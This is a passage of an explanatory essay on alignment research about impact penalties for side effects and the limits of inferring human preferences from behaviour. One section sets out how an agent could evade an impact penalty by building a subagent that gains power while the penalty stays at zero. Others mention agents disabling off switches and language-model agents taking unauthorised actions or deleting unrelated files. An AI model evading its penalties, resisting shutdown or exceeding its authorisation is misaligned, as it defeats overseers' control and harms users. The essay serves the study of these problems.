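where the sum runs over all N possible states s. Reach runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get to s, either from the baseline b or from the current state c. If there are ten states, all fully reachable from the baseline, and an action puts four of them permanently out of reach, d = 0.4. Breaking a hundred vases therefore costs more than breaking one. A simpler penalty, which asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, treats both as equally bad.

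A poor choice of baseline can cause bad behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, a world without the AI, avoids this but can cause a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to break, since the vase would have broken without the agent.

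The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The idea comes from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), and Krakovna and colleagues adopted it when they revised their paper. It also has a flaw. An agent driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, and spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty when compared with a crash.

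Attainable utility preservation, the method Turner and colleagues proposed, penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals:

penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ scales the penalty, as μ does. If the agent could collect 10 for each of two goals after doing nothing, but 6 and 11 after some action, the penalty is λ × (4 + 1)/20 = 0.25λ.

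The goals can be random because an action such as breaking equipment interferes with so many goals that a random set usually includes some of them. Five random goals were enough in small gridworlds. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown and so keeping abilities it would otherwise have lost.

Turner and colleagues' agent passed all five of the paper's tests when it had a perfect model of its world, including one in which it could disable its off switch. It failed the off-switch test when it had to learn without a model. The 2018 form of relative reachability failed the off-switch test and the vase test, but Turner and colleagues thought it would pass both if it used their baseline and also penalised gains.

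Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They calculated the penalty using a single randomly generated goal. In the task with the most unpredictable changes, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. In another task it still caused about 75% of the side effects, and in a third it caused 63% but earned less reward than the ordinary agent. When the penalty's weight, λ, was too high, the agent stopped moving.

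### Escaping the penalty with a subagent

In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Armstrong called attainable utility more promising than his own measures, which had worked only in narrow circumstances. But he also found a way an agent could get round its penalty. In his example, an agent earns a reward when a robot presses a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Any robot that enters one of the alcoves along the corridor gains the power to teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. The penalty depends on how soon the agent could teleport to a red button, so the agent zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest alcove.

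The agent can do better if it has parts for a second robot. Building the robot leaves the agent two moves from an alcove, so the penalty stays at zero. The agent then does nothing, which by definition incurs no penalty, while the new robot walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button.

Armstrong (2020) explains in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that the general problem is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can escape it by restricting its own future actions. With a subagent, the agent can gain more power than the penalty permits, but it cannot lose more. When the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, this undermines attainable utility preservation, which is supposed to limit power, far more than relative reachability. But Naiff and Goel point out that power also threatens relative reachability, because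 a powerful enough agent could change a great deal and still keep its options open. The subagent problem does not defeat twenty billion questions, which concerns the world and not the agent's abilities.

Turner, replying to Armstrong, called this the main open challenge for impact measures and later proposed penalising gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. A subagent that helped with the goal would then count as a gain. Armstrong answered that the agent could still keep the penalty at zero by programming the subagent so that continuing and pausing were equally good at every step of building it. Turner largely accepted this but expected a better way of measuring inaction to fix it. Oliver Habryka had been more pessimistic in 2019. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes his comments on a grant for Turner's work, in which he thought such research very unlikely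 to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment.

The subagent objection applies only to agents that can build or recruit a capable helper. It does not invalidate the gridworld results, but Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty that would work on very powerful AI, which would be able to build or recruit such a helper.

### Side effects in language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language-model agents in tests. Attempts to give such agents a general impact penalty appear to be rare. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something the user had not authorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. When the task was ambiguous, the figure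 was 38.8%. Among models that completed similar shares of their tasks, the rates differed by a factor of 4.7, so competence alone does not make an agent careful. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent finishes its task but also causes damage, such as deleting unrelated files. Users may not notice the damage because the task itself succeeded.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Its method penalises actions that overseers score very differently from a safe default, and adjusts the penalty's weight according to how often harm occurs.

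*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment with a narrower penalty. Language-model agents could do each other favours, some of which risked harming an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The penalty prevented less than half of the harm, even though the researchers could name that harm in advance.

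## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people want

Another way to make an AI safe is to have it work out what people want by watching what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward function that would explain their behaviour. If a woman picks coffee over tea every morning, the method infers that coffee gives her more reward. An AI that knows her reward function could then help her in situations she has never faced.

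Inferring what a person wants from her choices depends on how well she chooses. Many methods assume "noisy rationality", meaning that she picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If coffee is worth 1 more than tea, she picks it about 73% of the time. This allows for random slips, but people also repeat the same mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An AI that assumes noisy rationality cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late.

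### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treated behaviour as the output of two hidden parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns that reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. The AI sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to work backwards to R. (Sören Mindermann did this work at FHI, and the paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018.)

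At least three pairs explain the coffee drinker:

- She is rational and likes coffee.
- She is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what she likes least, and likes tea.
- She has no preference, and her planner produces coffee out of habit whatever the reward.

All three predict coffee every morning, but an AI that wanted to please her should serve coffee in the first case, tea in the second, and either in the third. Watching her for longer would not help, because the ambiguity remains even if the AI already knows what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

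Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities even when people choose perfectly. Doubling every reward does not change which choice is best, so behaviour cannot reveal the scale of the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour in a single environment also cannot reveal certain bonuses and penalties that depend on the situation and cancel out over time. The first ambiguity is harmless, and watching a perfect chooser in enough different environments would resolve the second. When the planner is unknown, the ambiguity is not harmless, and observing more environments does not resolve it.

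Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. A person who picks coffee over tea might love tea, hate both drinks or care only about the colour of the cup, and a suitable planner would still have her pick coffee.

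An AI that acts on its guess about what someone wants can go badly wrong. Regret is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and the AI serves either tea or coffee. If it serves tea to someone who scores coffee at 1 and tea at −1, its regret is 2, the worst possible. Always serving coffee risks the same regret, since she may have the opposite tastes. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 in either case, and no policy can guarantee less.

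More generally, let R be the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies. For any policy, the regret under R and the regret under −R add up to that gap, so at least one of them must be half of it or more. Since the AI cannot rule out either reward function, it cannot rule out regret of at least half the worst possible amount. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this bound in 2017 for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann applied it to inferring preferences from behaviour.

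### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Results like this usually lose their force once simpler explanations count as more likely, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. Occam's razor may therefore fail to rule out explanations that seem too complicated, such as that a woman loves tea but fails to get it every day.

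Suppose the shortest pair of planner and reward function that reproduces everything a person does takes a million bits. A program can run that pair to get her policy, build a planner that always outputs this policy, and set the reward to zero. If those extra steps take 100 bits, the explanation that she acts from habit, with zero reward, needs at most 1,000,100 bits.

Another short addition gives a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, together with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. This pair makes her perfectly rational, but implies that she wanted to spill her coffee every time she did. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a third pair, in which she always gets what she doesn't want.

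The reversal works on any pair. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(−R) = p(R). If p is a careful account of her biases and R a careful account of her tastes, the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour and gets every taste backwards. Reversing twice restores the original, so neither version can be much longer than the other:

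|K(p, R) − K(−p, −R)| ≤ c

K is the Kolmogorov complexity, and c is the most that any of these constructions can add to a program's length. The results require a "reasonable" programming language, one in which c is small. Otherwise, someone could invent a language in which the right answer takes one symbol and everything else takes millions.

Changing the definition of simplicity does not obviously help. If running time counts as well as program length, the habit explanation remains simple, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. The other two also remain simple if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a pair that used habit in some situations and the tailor-made reward in the rest could still meet that requirement.

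### What is proved and what is conjectured

These proofs alone don't show that Occam's razor picks a wrong answer. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length, so even a 10-bit difference favours the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1. If the explanation people would endorse were also the shortest, Occam's razor would pick it over the versions built from it. The argument therefore depends on Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9, which holds that the endorsed explanation is considerably longer than the shortest one.

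They give three reasons for the conjecture. An endorsed explanation has to describe bias in great detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of the coffee drinker would have to separate, in every situation, how much of the price she pays reflects her taste and how much reflects a number she happened to see. The three degenerate pairs contain almost no such detail, since each gives the same regret everywhere.

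People disagree about what counts as a mistake, both across and within cultures, and the same person may change her mind when someone presents the case differently. Her behaviour doesn't settle these disagreements, so any answer adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour, but they haven't found one.

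Critics objected that the endorsed explanation could be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, which is also enormously complex. An explanation that contains more information is not necessarily longer. The laws of physics and the starting state of the universe let us work out what would have happened otherwise, which a bare list of events does not, yet they may still be the shortest way to produce that list. The critics said that if the arguments for the conjecture were sound, they would discredit Occam's razor in physics as well.

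Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with physics. A theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts is worse than general relativity, but an engineer could use it without harm. Two explanations of a person's behaviour, however, can make identical predictions and still lead an AI to do opposite things. This explains why choosing the wrong explanation matters more for preferences, but it doesn't show that Occam's razor will lead to the wrong choice.

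Armstrong gives the better defence in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, where he claims that biases and preferences together contain more information than the whole policy. An endorsed pair of biases and preferences yields a person's behaviour and a measure of how mistaken each choice is. Unless some short procedure can calculate the mistakes from the behaviour alone, the pair must be longer than the policy. Nobody has found such a procedure, which is evidence for the conjecture but not proof. The conjecture is probably true, if only because nothing suggests that the brain is built as a single planner acting on a single reward function, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour need not contain either.

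In their published reviews, the NeurIPS reviewers of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) had found the same weak point. One reviewer wanted an upper limit on the constant c, because "among the simplest" means little if c is large, and wanted more support for the assumption that the endorsed pair is complex. This reviewer also noted that the regret bound was not new, but raised the paper's score after finding Armstrong and Mindermann's defence of the complexity assumption convincing. Another reviewer complained that the paper included no experiments with humans, although it was about human irrationality. In the version they revised afterwards, Armstrong and Mindermann call the disputed step a conjecture.

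Another proposal is to identify goals by how efficiently they explain behaviour. A policy counts as pursuing a goal only if every policy that achieves it at least as well is much more complex than the goal and the agent's beliefs combined, where complexity includes computing time. "Win at chess" meets this test for a strong chess program, because the goal is short and playing that well is hard. "Do exactly what this woman does" fails, because that goal is as complex as her behaviour. The test rules out the tailor-made reward, but it does so by looking only for goals that an agent pursues well. It therefore excludes the anti-rational tea lover by assumption and helps less with someone who often fails to get what she wants.

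### Adding what observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. To infer what people want, an AI needs at least one normative assumption, an assumption about what people value or what counts as a mistake, which it cannot learn from observation alone. For example, assuming that people usually do what they want is enough to reject the anti-rational tea lover.

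People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. In Armstrong's view, they can do so only because they share assumptions about how behaviour reflects preferences. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* attributes this to a theory of mind, the capacity to model other people's motives and reasoning, which is similar from person to person. Using it feels simple, but nobody knows how to write it as a program.

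Looking at an agent's internal reasoning can help. The paper's appendix describes Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and bets against Bob. She may want to win his money and base her bet on the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and base it on how confident he looks. She makes the same bet in both cases, but her reasoning differs. To interpret that reasoning, an AI still has to know which parts of her brain represent cards, winning or Bob. Armstrong later argued that even an agent's complete algorithm does not determine its reward function.

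In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for building a utility function out of a person's preferences. The Future of Life Institute (2019) described it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the right assumptions. The central assumption is that preferences are found in the comparisons people make in their minds. A partial preference compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as having coffee or tea tomorrow morning. The theorem about behaviour does not apply to this comparison because it is a fact about a person's thinking.

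According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the AI sorts partial preferences by level and combines them from the top down. Preferences about one's own preferences come first and can change how the rest are combined. Suppose the coffee drinker's liking for the taste of coffee has a weight of 3 and her wish to sleep well, which favours tea, has a weight of 2. She also wishes she cared more about her health, which doubles the weight on sleep to 4. Tea now wins by 4 to 3, even though she has never chosen it.

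The agenda is far from programmable. It needs a way to find these comparisons in a brain, or to ask about them without creating new preferences. It also has to extend preferences formed in everyday situations to every possible world. Armstrong chose a utility function for its stability under self-modification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against representing human preferences with utility functions, partly because some human values may have no common scale. By 2022, the year he co-founded Aligned AI, Armstrong was working on how to extend concepts sensibly to new situations, such as deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog (AXRP episode 18, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022).

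### Learning people's biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn the planner instead of being given it. They simulated people moving around small grids, some of whom gave in to nearby temptations, some of whom underestimated risks, and some of whom planned only a few steps ahead. The AI could assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments, but this alone was not enough, because the person could be anti-rational in all of them.

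They therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, the AI was first given tasks along with the person's reward in each. It trained a neural network to imitate the planner on these tasks, then used that network to infer rewards in new ones. The other version started by assuming that people were close to optimal and adjusted from there. Learning the bias sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They concluded that AI would need some built-in knowledge of human biases, at least for the foreseeable future.

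When an AI knows a person's bias, that person's mistakes can help it learn what they want. *Human irrationality (2021)* gives the example of a person near a hole with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which shows the AI which reward that is.

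Economists have worked on the same problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes a study of professional tennis players in which researchers could safely assume a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. With that reward and some assumptions limiting what the players could believe, the researchers could infer from the serves how the players thought each strategy affected their chances. An observer can't assume the coffee drinker's reward in the same way, because her wants are what the observer is trying to infer.

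*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent (2026)* considers people who are still learning to choose well. If an AI assumes only that a person's average regret eventually disappears, it can in general learn her favourite option in each situation but not how she ranks the others. If it instead assumes she is noisily rational, it can estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she visits each situation.

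### Language models trained on text and ratings

Developers of language models make assumptions of this kind whenever they train on human ratings. People compare two answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of choosing an answer equal the difference in reward between the two answers. This again assumes that people are noisily rational, which excludes anti-rational raters but treats any systematic mistake as a preference.

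Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces it with

log odds = η + β × (difference in reward)

where β is how much attention the rater pays and η is a default, such as a tendency to pick whatever comes first. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate the three. If 70% of people pick coffee, the log odds are 0.85. They may like coffee better by 0.85. Or they may like tea better by 1, with a default of 1.85 because coffee is at the top of the menu. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, any reward function fits.

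Uneven attention can mislead the standard method even when most raters prefer the better answer in every comparison. In Xing's example, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to notice. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, and the lopsided result against C pushes B's score above A's. More ratings of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong order. This matters for safety because the flaws that are hardest to notice may also be the most serious.

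Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Even the best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the votes unexplained, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The effect was small, and pooling different people and questions could also produce it. Response times may help to separate the explanations. In an experiment where 25 people judged the angles of rotated bars, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But using response times to interpret ratings also requires assuming that a slow choice means the options were close.

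Human text seems to offer a way around this problem, because people write down what they want and what they regret. Armstrong suggested that an AI with a good grasp of human concepts might get most of the assumptions it needs from an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. He expected this to come closer to working than other approaches, but not to work as it stood. The suggestion is much more practical now than when he made it, because language models can already describe common biases and discuss whether a choice was a mistake.

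But writing is also behaviour. A perfectly anti-rational tea lover would also write that she loves coffee, so an AI that believes her is assuming that people mostly mean what they write. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models (2026)*, which cites Armstrong and Mindermann, proves a related limit for models built from someone's personal archive. If two possible versions of a person would have left the same archive but want different things, any method that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time about one of them. This limit applies to passive records, but a model that can ask the person a question may get an answer the archive does not contain.
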